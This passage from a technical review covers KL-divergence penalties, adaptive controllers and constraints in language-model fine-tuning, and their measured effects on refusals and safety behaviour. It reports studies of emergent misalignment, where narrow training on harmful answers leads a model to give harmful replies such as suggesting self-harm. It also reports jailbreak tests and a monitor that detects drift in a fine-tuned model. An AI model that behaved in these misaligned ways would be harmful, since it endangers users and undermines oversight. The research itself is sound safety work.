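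The proof assumes positive losses, but a reference KL begins at zero. More importantly, the theorem is meant for losses whose scale is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues compare rescaling a loss to a change of units, and for a depth estimate it often is one, since the task is the same whether the error is in centimetres or metres. But a divergence budget of 0.1 nats permits very different changes in behaviour from one of 10 nats. The method is designed to treat K and 100K as the same loss, so it can't distinguish between these budgets.

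The invariance protects against one of the coding mistakes described earlier. Averaging the penalty over 400 tokens instead of summing it divides K by 400, and the logarithm turns this factor into a constant that drops out of the gradient. Adding ε removes some of this protection. For an answer that diverges by 4 nats in total, ln(1 + K) has an effective weight of 0.2 if the code sums over tokens and about 0.0025 if it averages, so summing still anchors the model about 80 times as strongly.

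Developers can weight the logarithms to restore some control. Dai, Fei and Lu (2023), in *Improvable Gap Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, minimise a weighted sum of log losses, giving more weight to tasks whose loss is still high compared with its average early in training. For a KL penalty, this rule would correctly raise the weight as the model drifted. But the weights of two losses always add up to 2, so the penalty's weight can at most double, while the logarithm divides its gradient by K, which keeps growing as the model drifts.

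### Logarithms in safety fine-tuning and unlearning

Some published safety training methods take the logarithm of a loss, usually one that the developer wants to increase. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner et al., 2024) tries to make a chat model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One part of the training objective keeps the model good at harmless text, another pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, and a third raises its prediction loss on harmful answers. The paper takes the logarithm of this last loss because it can grow large enough to dominate the other parts.

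The objective subtracts the logarithm of the harmful loss A, so the push to increase A is proportional to ∇A/A and weakens as A grows. This weakening is useful here because once the model is bad at predicting harmful answers, pushing further has little benefit and could damage its other abilities. A also begins well above zero, so the push doesn't spike at the start.

The defence worked well in its main test. After an attacker trained each model on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest of three learning rates, the average harmfulness score was 0.12 for the defended 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.73 for the original. A version without the noise term reached 0.77, so the defence depended heavily on that term. The comparison doesn't isolate the logarithm's contribution. Also, the term that protects harmless abilities, which serves as the anchor, is an ordinary cross-entropy with no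 logarithm applied to it.

Unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular text, uses a similar device. The direct approach is gradient ascent, meaning training that raises the prediction loss on the text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that this soon ruins the whole model, because the push stays just as strong after the model has forgotten. The proposed replacement compares the model with a reference. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as

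(2/β) · ln( 1 + s^β ),

where s is the new model's probability of the text divided by the reference model's, and β is a smoothing setting and not a penalty coefficient. Differentiating with respect to the log-probability gives a push of 2s^β/(1 + s^β). This is 1 at the start, when s is 1. With β at 0.9, the value used in that paper, it has fallen to 0.03 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely than under the reference.

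Both methods use the logarithm to make a push fade out once it has succeeded. A divergence penalty is meant to keep K small, so it is needed most when K is large, which is when the logarithm would make it fade. Neither result is a reason to expect that log-scaling a reference KL would protect refusals.

There appears to be no published controlled test of that combination. Researchers who have studied anchoring and safety together, such as Elcock and colleagues, have used the plain form. The case against log-scaling is therefore based on mathematics and toy problems, and large networks may differ in some respects. Gradient noise, for example, could carry a model over the hump that traps it in the illustration, or keep it from settling close to the reference at all.

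As with the estimators, a fair test would compare log-scaled and plain penalties at the same final divergence rather than the same λ, with several random seeds for each. It should also report how much the final divergence varies between seeds. If large models have two resting points, as the illustration does, runs with identical settings could end up either almost untrained or almost unconstrained by the penalty, and averaging them would hide both outcomes.

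## Schedules, feedback controllers and explicit constraints

Log-scaling weakens the penalty as the model drifts. Developers can instead change λ deliberately, on a preset schedule or in response to measured divergence. Feedback can hold the divergence near a chosen value. Whether this limits drift from the starting model depends on the reference model, which several well-known methods change during training.

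### Preset schedules

A schedule makes λ a function of the training step. The *Kl Divergence Rlhf Tutorial*, an online guide, describes the annealed version as keeping the model close to the reference early in training and letting it move further away later. Keeping early updates small makes some sense because the model is still poor at the task.

If training runs long enough to settle, only the last value of λ matters. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives the rewarded answer 10 per cent of the time, λ = 0.5 holds the divergence at 0.41 nats. Lowering λ to 0.25 lets it rise to 1.58 nats, the same as with a constant λ of 0.25. Raising λ back to 0.5 returns the optimum to 0.41 nats, but the model may be slow to reach it, because reinforcement learning adjusts only the answers the model writes, and by then it may rarely write the answers it used to give.

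Most runs stop before they converge, so the result also depends on the learning rate and the time spent at each penalty weight. A schedule can't correct for any of this, because two runs with different random seeds follow the same schedule even if one has drifted five times as far from the reference model as the other.

### PPO's doubling rule

PPO trains in rounds. The model writes a batch of answers, and the program then makes several passes over them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to stop these passes from moving the policy too far from the one that wrote the batch. One version of their method subtracts β · KL(old policy ‖ new policy) from the objective and adjusts β after each round:

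- if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- if the KL is above the target times 1.5, double β.

The new β applies only to the next round, so it does not correct a round that has already overshot the target. Schulman and colleagues saw few large misses of the target. They also found that the starting value of β hardly matters, since six doublings take it from 1 to 64. They used feedback because a single β rarely suited different problems, or even different stages of the same one.

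"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports only a small improvement from adjusting the penalty through feedback. The tests covered seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, and scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, averaged 0.82 and became the standard form of PPO.

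This rule does not limit drift from the starting model, because it measures KL from the old policy, which is replaced each round. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten rounds that each hit a target of 0.01 nats and move in the same direction end up about 1 nat from the starting model, not 0.1.

### A target distance from the original model

Ziegler and colleagues applied feedback to the divergence from the original reference model, so that they could compare runs with different seeds fairly. After each batch, their program computes

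e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

Because of the limit on e, β changes by at most 2 per cent per update. Doubling it takes about 35 updates, and a tenfold increase takes about 116. A divergence of ten times the target raises β by the same 2 per cent as one that is 20 per cent above it.

The slow response can cause the divergence to overshoot its target early in training. The divergence starts at zero, so β falls by 2 per cent per batch until the divergence comes within 20 per cent of its target. If that takes 200 batches, β will have dropped to about 1/57 of its starting value, and the divergence must then stay well above the target for another 200 or so batches before β climbs back. Ziegler and colleagues' runs on writing style lasted about 1,950 batches, which leaves time to recover, but a run of a few hundred batches could end during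 the overshoot.

How tightly a KL target constrains the model also depends on the length of the answers. One experiment used a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 400-token answer, the same target allows 0.02 nats per token.

### What happened to the controllers

Several libraries copied this rule. RL4LMs uses the same limit of 0.2 and the same factor of 0.1. In version 0.11.4 of the TRL training library, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* used adaptive control by default, with a starting coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. TRL multiplied the error by the batch size divided by the horizon. With the default batch of 128 answers, β could change by at most 0.26 per cent per batch, and doubling it at that rate took about 270 batches. A setting called *target_kl*, unrelated to the controller's target, could stop the passes over a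 batch early.

The current version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* uses a fixed coefficient, 0.05 by default, with no target or horizon. It logs the divergence from the reference model and the divergence between consecutive policies separately, and warns that they are not the same. The first is the right one for monitoring drift from the starting model.

Lambert notes that TRL's rewrite deleted the controller, but does not say why. The method's drawbacks are a plausible explanation. Choosing a target takes as much thought as choosing a coefficient, the target depends on the length of the answers, and the controller responds slowly. Lambert also sees interest shifting from regularising towards the reference model to regularising towards the policy that generated the training answers. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that a regulariser should give a stable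 boundary, keep the weight on each token bounded and pull the policy back smoothly when it moves away. It finds that standard KL penalties can fall short because their gradients depend on probability ratios, which can be extreme for rare tokens.

Not every library dropped the controller. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* both document versions based on Ziegler and colleagues' rule.

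### Newer controllers

*Pixelis* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, uses a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. The controller smooths the measured KL divergence and targets 0.15 nats per token, the middle of a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20. The developers chose the settings so that the KL would reach its target within 200 steps and overshoot by less than 10 per cent.

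The sum of past errors can change β much faster than Ziegler and colleagues' rule does. If the divergence stayed near zero for 34 updates, the sum would reach its limit and β would be falling by almost 30 per cent per update. The target may also permit a large change even when the controller works as designed, since at 0.15 nats per token a 400-token answer can diverge by 60 nats.

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, applies feedback to a different training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Let M be the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training minus the rise in the rejected answer's. The loss is −ln σ(βM), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and its gradient has size

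β · σ(−βM) · ‖∇M‖.

Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop multiplies an underlying β by 1 + 4H for each batch, where H measures the model's uncertainty. The slow loop averages the KL over recent steps and multiplies the underlying β by exp(0.01 · e), where e is the average's relative distance from a target of 0.04. It ignores distances under 10 per cent and keeps the underlying β between 0.05 and 2.

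The slow loop may adjust β in the wrong direction. It raises β when the model has drifted too far, which makes sense at the optimum, where a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. But Chai also argues that a high β enlarges the updates and causes drift. By the gradient formula, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 enlarges the gradient for any pair with M below about 8.8 nats. Few pairs are likely to reach that value in Chai's runs, which had 120 steps and a target of 0.04. Adam would cancel much of a uniform change in gradient size, so the effect is hard to predict.

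Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs with a single seed. Two language-model judges preferred DualLoop's answers to the static version's 86.3 per cent of the time, and to an annealed version's 86.0 per cent of the time. Removing the smoothing lowered the win rate from 86 to 78 per cent, and removing the fast loop lowered it to 80. The static version used β = 0.2, the best and largest of the three values Chai tried. DualLoop starts at 0.1, and its fast loop raises β to 0.5 when H is 1. Part of DualLoop's advantage may therefore come from a higher β, which a wider sweep could have tested.

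Chai reports win rates but not the divergence each model reached, so it is unclear whether the slow loop kept to its target. Adaptive control reduced the damage to safety but didn't prevent it. On prompts designed to test safety, the judges preferred DualLoop to the static version 83.3 per cent of the time, but to the untrained model only 30.5 per cent.

### Resetting the reference

Some methods change the reference instead of λ. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) says that the reference can be the original fine-tuned model or the policy from the previous iteration. With the second choice, the penalty limits the size of a single step. The paper's proofs assume a fixed reference, so in that case they cover one iteration at a time.

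Resetting the reference also resets the measured divergence to zero. The table shows the earlier example with λ = 0.5, where training settles and the developer then makes the new model the reference.

| Round | Rewarded answer | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

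The divergence on the developer's chart falls while the real drift grows. Each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 7.4, so n rounds have the same effect as dividing λ by n.

*KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) describes the same problem in control theory, where a controller must keep varying its actions slightly to learn how a system responds. If each policy becomes the next reference, these variations die out. To prevent this, the paper flattens each policy before using it as a reference, by raising its probabilities to a power below one. It also notes that when the reference keeps changing, each iteration improves a different objective rather than a fixed one.

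He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the original model in the penalty. PPO for language models usually restrains the policy twice, with clipping around the current policy and a KL penalty towards the starting model. As the two models separate, He and colleagues argue, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. They replace the two restraints with one weighted penalty:

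β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) ],

where π₀ is the starting model, πₜ is the current one and α is between 0 and 1. This equals a single penalty towards a blended reference, proportional to π₀^α · πₜ^(1−α), which moves as πₜ does.

The blended reference moves, but as long as α is above zero it does not drift without limit. Let s be the change since the start in the log-odds of one answer over another, and Δr the difference in their rewards. Each exactly solved round gives

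new s = (1 − α) · s + Δr/β,

which settles at s = Δr/(αβ). An ordinary penalty towards the starting model with coefficient αβ has the same optimum. With β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the method ends up anchoring as weakly as λ = 0.05. At α = 0 nothing holds the model to its start, and s grows in every round.

He and colleagues tested two versions of the joint penalty on a dataset of requests for help. These beat the starting model in 88.4 and 90.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 80.9 per cent for standard PPO. A weaker pull towards the starting model could explain such a gain, but their plot of reward against KL divergence shows that the joint penalty earned more reward at the same divergence, especially at larger divergences. The exact optimum of an ordinary penalty already gives the most reward possible for its divergence, so the joint penalty must have helped training get closer to that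 optimum.

Ma and colleagues replace the fixed reference with lightly edited versions of the policy's answers, written by the original model. The policy learns from an edited answer only if that answer earns a higher reward than the one it corrects. In their runs, the policy stayed close to the edited answers while its KL divergence from the original model kept rising. On code generation, the method scored 30.8 per cent higher in relative terms than DAPO, a recent reinforcement-learning algorithm.

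This approach is good at catching incoherent text but is unlikely to protect a behaviour that the reward discourages. If a reward model scores compliance above refusal, a rewrite that restores a refusal scores lower than the answer it corrects, so the filter discards it.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps the original reference but applies the penalty only to correct answers. It rescales each model's probabilities for those answers to sum to one, then penalises the forward KL between the two resulting distributions. A model can then go from 10 to 100 per cent correct without any penalty, provided it keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. The same change would raise an ordinary reverse KL to 2.30 nats. This removes the conflict between learning the task and keeping varied solutions,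 but it does not limit total drift or cover wrong answers.

### A limit with its own multiplier

The Lagrangian method enforces a limit K ≤ δ by turning training into a contest over

L + λ · (K − δ),

in which training lowers the expression by changing the model's weights and raises it by changing λ, the multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the simplest version, which alternates two updates:

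1. λ ← max(0, λ + η · (K − δ));
2. take an ordinary training step on L + λK.

Here η is the multiplier's step size. λ rises while the model is over budget, which strengthens the pull towards the reference, and falls, possibly to zero, while the model is under budget. If η is 0, λ never changes and the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty.

The update changes λ by addition, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' rule changes it by multiplication, but both accumulate past errors and relax the penalty whenever the model is under budget. A demanding task is therefore likely to use up the whole budget, so δ should be no higher than the drift the developer would accept.

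The one-parameter illustration from the discussion of log-scaling shows how the divergence changes over successive updates. With the task's optimum at a = 4 and a budget of 1 nat, the right multiplier is 1.83. If λ starts at zero and both step sizes are 0.1, the divergence passes 1 nat after five updates, peaks at 2.77 after ten and is still at 1.35 after twenty, before falling back towards the limit. Raising the multiplier's step size, η, to 1 lowers the peak to 1.72 nats, but the divergence then drops to 0.80 before it settles. A log barrier would have kept the model within budget throughout, given small enough steps.

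Meeting the budget at the end may not undo changes made during the overshoot. A refusal that disappeared at 2.77 nats might not return at 1 nat, because many different models lie at the same distance from the reference. Starting λ above zero or raising the learning rate gradually should reduce the overshoot.

### The case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason they give is that some trade-offs can't be reached with any fixed weight. Their example is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, or about 0.52. The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c · sin(x), which curves downwards over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at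 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At c = 1 the two ends tie.

This argument is weaker for a plain KL penalty. If the model could represent any distribution over answers, the average reward would be a linear function of its probabilities and the KL a convex one, so some fixed λ would reach every trade-off. Real networks can't represent every distribution, and their losses are not convex in their parameters, so there may be gaps in the trade-offs a fixed λ can reach, but their size in language-model fine-tuning is unknown. The clearest example so far is the log-scaled penalty, which can't hold the model at 1 nat in the illustration.

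A more practical argument for constraints is that they are easier to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. When they instead imposed a constraint and used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for its multiplier, 15 hit the target. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow fast enough. Accuracy was 84 per cent with the constraint and 74 per cent with the penalty that came closest to the target.

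They acknowledge that a finer search could have found a working coefficient, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another example, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, the search for a coefficient took seven runs. The multiplier added at most 5 per cent to the time of a single run in their two timing tests.

Their third argument for constraints is accountability. A developer can lower a penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01 and call it tuning, even though the change permits more drift. Raising the limit δ from 0.1 to 1 nat openly weakens the requirement, and anyone with both models can check whether the new model meets it. For trained-in behaviour, this may be the best reason to use a constraint.

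### Oscillation and noisy measurements

The Lagrangian method also has drawbacks. On the cosine example, plain alternating updates do not converge. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated ones but adds another setting to tune. They also acknowledge that a penalty suits a soft preference with no natural threshold, and that a constraint met on the training data may be violated on new data.

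Noise is a particular problem for KL in reinforcement learning, where it is estimated from a small sample of answers. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2 nats across answers, a batch of 64 gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.25 nats, a quarter of a 1-nat budget. Small multiplier steps average out much of this noise but slow the controller's response. PPO's doubling rule is more sensitive to noise, because a bad estimate from one batch can double β.

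Averaging does not help much when most readings are too low, as the k3 estimator's were in the earlier example of a narrow distribution. A controller using those readings with a limit of 1 nat would lower λ even though the true divergence was over the limit. The plain log-ratio, k1, is usually the better input for a controller.

### Choosing the limit

With a constraint, the developer chooses δ instead of λ. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained policies under explicit KL budgets and varied the budget in ten domains, including simulated locomotion and object manipulation. In most of them, performance stayed flat or fell as the budget grew, so the paper recommends a small budget by default, though one puzzle task needed a larger one. These results concern task success, and the best budget for the task may still be too large to preserve some behaviour the developer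 wants to keep.

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, propose deriving the penalty coefficient from how easily an observer could tell the fine-tuned model from the reference model. A monitor reads a model's answers one at a time and adds up the log-ratio of their probabilities under the fine-tuned and reference models. It stops the model when the total passes ln(1/α), where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. Each answer from the fine-tuned model adds K nats on average, so detection takes about ln(1/α)/K answers. With α at 0.05, that is about 30 answers at 0.1 nats each, or 3 at 1 nat each.

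The fine-tuned model collects reward until the monitor stops it. The expected number of answers before then is proportional to 1/K, so the expected total reward is proportional to r̄/K, where r̄ is the average reward per answer. Let β* be the highest r̄/K that any policy can reach. Then r̄ − β*K is zero for the best policy and at most zero for every other, so the best policy also maximises the usual penalised objective with coefficient β*. Harris and colleagues interpret β* as the most reward obtainable per unit of detectability.

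Bisection finds β* by repeatedly training a model with a candidate coefficient and checking the sign of r̄ − βK. The coefficient is too small if the sign is positive and too large if it is negative. Each check requires a complete reinforcement-learning run, and narrowing the range for β* from a width of 1 to 0.01 takes seven runs.

The method also requires the reference model's average reward to be negative. Otherwise the best strategy would be to leave the model unchanged, since it would then escape detection and collect reward forever. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference model's average reward and a further margin, ρ, from every reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy for a fixed coefficient, but it does change β*. The table gives the result for the two-outcome example, with a starting success rate of 10 per cent and a reward of 1.

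| Margin ρ | β* | Success rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 97% | 2.10 |

ρ therefore determines how far the model moves, much as λ did. Its meaning is clearer, since Harris and colleagues describe it as the smallest improvement that would make training worthwhile. But this is a judgement about the value of the task, and does not specify how much change in other behaviour is acceptable.

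The experiments used a deliberately simple task, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B to continue the prompt "Once upon a time" with a reward for the number of characters written. A separate model judged the coherence of the stories. Bisection found models near the bend in the trade-off curve, where further increases in length began to reduce coherence much more. For Qwen, a grid of coefficients with the same number of runs sometimes missed that region, and its models clustered nearer the extremes.

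The chosen models were still easy to tell from the originals. With α at 0.05, a monitor that had trained its own version of the Qwen model detected the change after 1.08 stories on average, and a monitor with access to the actual fine-tuned model detected it after one. Under the theory's bound, detection after a single story requires a divergence of at least 3 nats.

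## Penalties on the training data: effects on trained-in behaviour

The penalty compares the new model with the reference model on some chosen text. Using the fine-tuning examples takes the least extra compute, because the new model processes them anyway. Experiments suggest that keeping the two models close on these examples helps preserve refusals, but does not guarantee it. Raising λ reduces drift on average, though unevenly across behaviours, and how much it hurts performance on the new task depends on how unlikely the new answers are under the reference model.

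### Fifteen behaviours after training on mathematics or code

Elcock and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, in which models learned mathematics or programming. They measured 15 dimensions of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, acceptance of shutdown, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and adherence to formatting instructions. To test the penalty, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on each task with four values of λ.

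Each value of λ gave 112 test results to compare with the original models. A statistical test with a margin of five percentage points classified each result as shifted, equivalent or indeterminate.

| λ | Average absolute drift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

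At λ = 0.05 the penalty does little. Average drift falls by 9 per cent, and one more result counts as shifted than without a penalty. At λ = 0.5 average drift has halved, but 13 results have still clearly shifted. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain some of the difference between neighbouring rows, but probably not the fall across the whole table.

Some results are in the indeterminate column because the tests were small. The two hallucination tests had 250 prompts each. This gives a margin of error of about six percentage points when the rate is near 50 per cent, so even an unchanged model could fail to qualify as equivalent.

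Elcock and colleagues found that some of the improvements from unpenalised training also shrank as λ rose. Part of the fall from 4.68 to 2.29 points therefore reflects lost improvements, and the table measures how well the penalty preserved the original model rather than how safe the resulting model was.

The team also looked for internal changes related to refusal by measuring the distance between a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In the Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, this distance was 0.87 of its original value at λ = 0.05 and recovered to 0.92 at higher coefficients. Across models and checkpoints, changes in the distance had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in refusal behaviour. This is some evidence that a penalty on mathematical text affects how the model represents harmful requests, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for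 the correlation is 0.54 to 0.92.

Stopping the training early is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a penalty. When the Qwen2.5 model learned mathematics without a penalty, its instruction-following score had fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.83 at the end. Some behaviours, including sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion), recovered partway through training, but the model's internal representations kept moving away from the original even then. Elcock and colleagues conclude that much of the drift can occur by the time the model has learned the task, which leaves no good time to stop.

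### Emergent misalignment

Some datasets damage a model's trained-in behaviour far more than mathematics problems do. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question.

The effect is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varied between evaluation questions. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset. None gave a strong run with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, so changing the pace of training does not seem to be an easy way to avoid the effect.

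A penalty on the harmful data itself works much better. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested it as a safeguard for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four fields: code, law, medicine or security. Another language model judged the trained model's replies to 24 general questions and 30 held-out questions from the same field. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

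With λ at 0.1, the model trained on legal advice gave misaligned replies to 2.21 per cent of the general questions, compared with 25.29 per cent without a penalty. The reduction was at least 90 per cent in all four fields. Incoherent replies also fell, from 22.67 to 2.25 per cent for the legal model.

The model also learned less from its examples. Misaligned replies to legal questions fell from 22.73 to 8.73 per cent. Here that rate measures how well the model learned what its data taught, though few people would want a model to give harmful legal advice. A model trained on a customer's unusual but legitimate dataset could also learn less from it.

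Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment with five coefficients. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies to general questions ("broad") and to questions from the training field ("narrow").

| λ | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
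| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The best coefficient differs between datasets. With the code data, λ = 0.03 removes 87 per cent of the broad misalignment and barely reduces narrow learning. With the legal data, the same coefficient removes only 27 per cent, so a developer who tuned λ on the code data and reused it on the legal data would leave most of the misalignment in place. The effect also changes abruptly as λ increases. On the legal data, most of the improvement comes between 0.03 and 0.1, and by 0.3 the model learns almost nothing from its examples.

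At λ = 0.1, the legal model kept 12 per cent of its broad misalignment and 40 per cent of its narrow misalignment. The penalty therefore had a larger proportional effect on general questions, which were not used to compute it, than on the kind of text that was used. This is the study's most encouraging result for protecting refusals with a penalty on unrelated data, although the training answers here were harmful.

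All these scores come from single runs. The legal result at λ = 0.1 is 2.21 per cent in the main comparison and 2.96 in the sweep, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of a percentage point or less between rows mean little, but the drop from 25 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent is far larger. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, setting λ = 0.1 similarly reduced broad misalignment after legal training from 40.83 to 5.83 per cent, and narrow misalignment from 31.33 to 7.67.

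The range of useful coefficients also depends on what the penalty measures. Kaczér and colleagues tried the same five values with LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between the two models' internal activations instead of KL. LDIFS had almost no effect on broad misalignment at any of the five values. Activation distance isn't measured in nats, as KL is, so the coefficients may simply have been too small.

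Mixing harmless examples into the training data was a strong alternative to the KL penalty. The best version used examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does, and excluded refusals because they made later answers less coherent. Adding 5 per cent of such examples to the legal data cut the 7-billion-parameter model's broad misalignment to 0.79 per cent and left narrow misalignment at 21.73 per cent. But 15 per cent of the model's general replies were incoherent, compared with 2 per cent under the penalty. In the 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment was lower with the penalty than with this method in three of the four fields, so neither is clearly better at preventing it.

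The penalty's protection may not last through later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to generalise.

### The cost on unfamiliar tasks

The same coefficient that let a model partly learn to give bad legal advice completely prevented learning on another task. Kaczér and colleagues generated arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In the first version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so the model has to read "4 + 2" as 8. Two harder versions rearrange more of the operators. The researchers also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

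| Task | Before training | Trained, λ = 0 | Trained, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 |
| Swapped operators, version 1 | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| Swapped operators, version 2 | 1.00 | 34.30 | 1.00 |
| Swapped operators, version 3 | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 |
| Faroese questions | 0.00 | 41.60 | 44.55 |

The Faroese result shows that the penalty doesn't block all new learning, and it may have helped. The single penalised run scored 44.55 per cent, while five runs without a penalty averaged 40.68 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

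The model scored at or near zero on both kinds of task before training, so its initial accuracy did not predict which one the penalty would block. The probability that the reference model assigns to the correct answers is probably a better predictor. In the Faroese test, the correct answer is a phrase copied from a passage. Qwen can already do this in other languages, so it probably assigned the correct phrase a fairly high probability even when its own wording did not match exactly. In the swapped arithmetic, the reference model assigns a high probability to a different number.

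Developers can check this before training by computing the reference model's cross-entropy on the training answers. The loss on the tokens that express the new behaviour is more informative than the average over the whole answer, because the model may predict most of the answer easily.

The failure on swapped arithmetic is more complete than the stated λ would predict. Suppose the penalty is forward KL, and the code averages it over the same tokens as the cross-entropy. Let d(y) be the frequency of token y in the training data after a given text. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

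π(y) = ( d(y) + λ · π₀(y) ) / (1 + λ).

The best model is a weighted average of the data and the reference. At λ = 0.1 the data make up 91 per cent of it, so a model that reached this optimum would usually write the new number. Reverse KL gives a similar result. By the earlier formula for supervised fine-tuning, a token with a probability of 0.1 per cent under the reference model would rise to about 97 per cent.

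The penalty's effective weight in the experiment may therefore have been greater than 0.1, for example because the code summed the penalty over tokens while averaging the cross-entropy. It is less likely that the run was too short to reach the optimum, since the same training without a penalty reached at least 30 per cent and the penalty's gradient starts at zero.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced accuracy gains more gradually. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics with GRPO, using three random seeds for each penalty coefficient λ. Accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent before training to 90.7 without a penalty, 87.7 at λ = 0.1 and 78.3 at λ = 0.3. At λ = 1 it fell to 61.3, and the average reward fell as well. Reward should not fall at the exact optimum, because the reference model has zero penalty and moving away from it improves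 the objective only if reward rises. The largest coefficient seems to have disrupted training itself.

### Jailbreaks and personality questions

A penalty can preserve one safety-related behaviour without improving another. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on harmless data, holding the data, optimiser settings and LoRA adapter size fixed. The data covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and training runs ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. One objective added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

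The team tested refusals with five jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules. They also used questionnaires on the "Dark Triad" traits of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In the longest runs, ordinary supervised fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to endorse these traits. With the KL penalty, the researchers found no measurable change at any training length.

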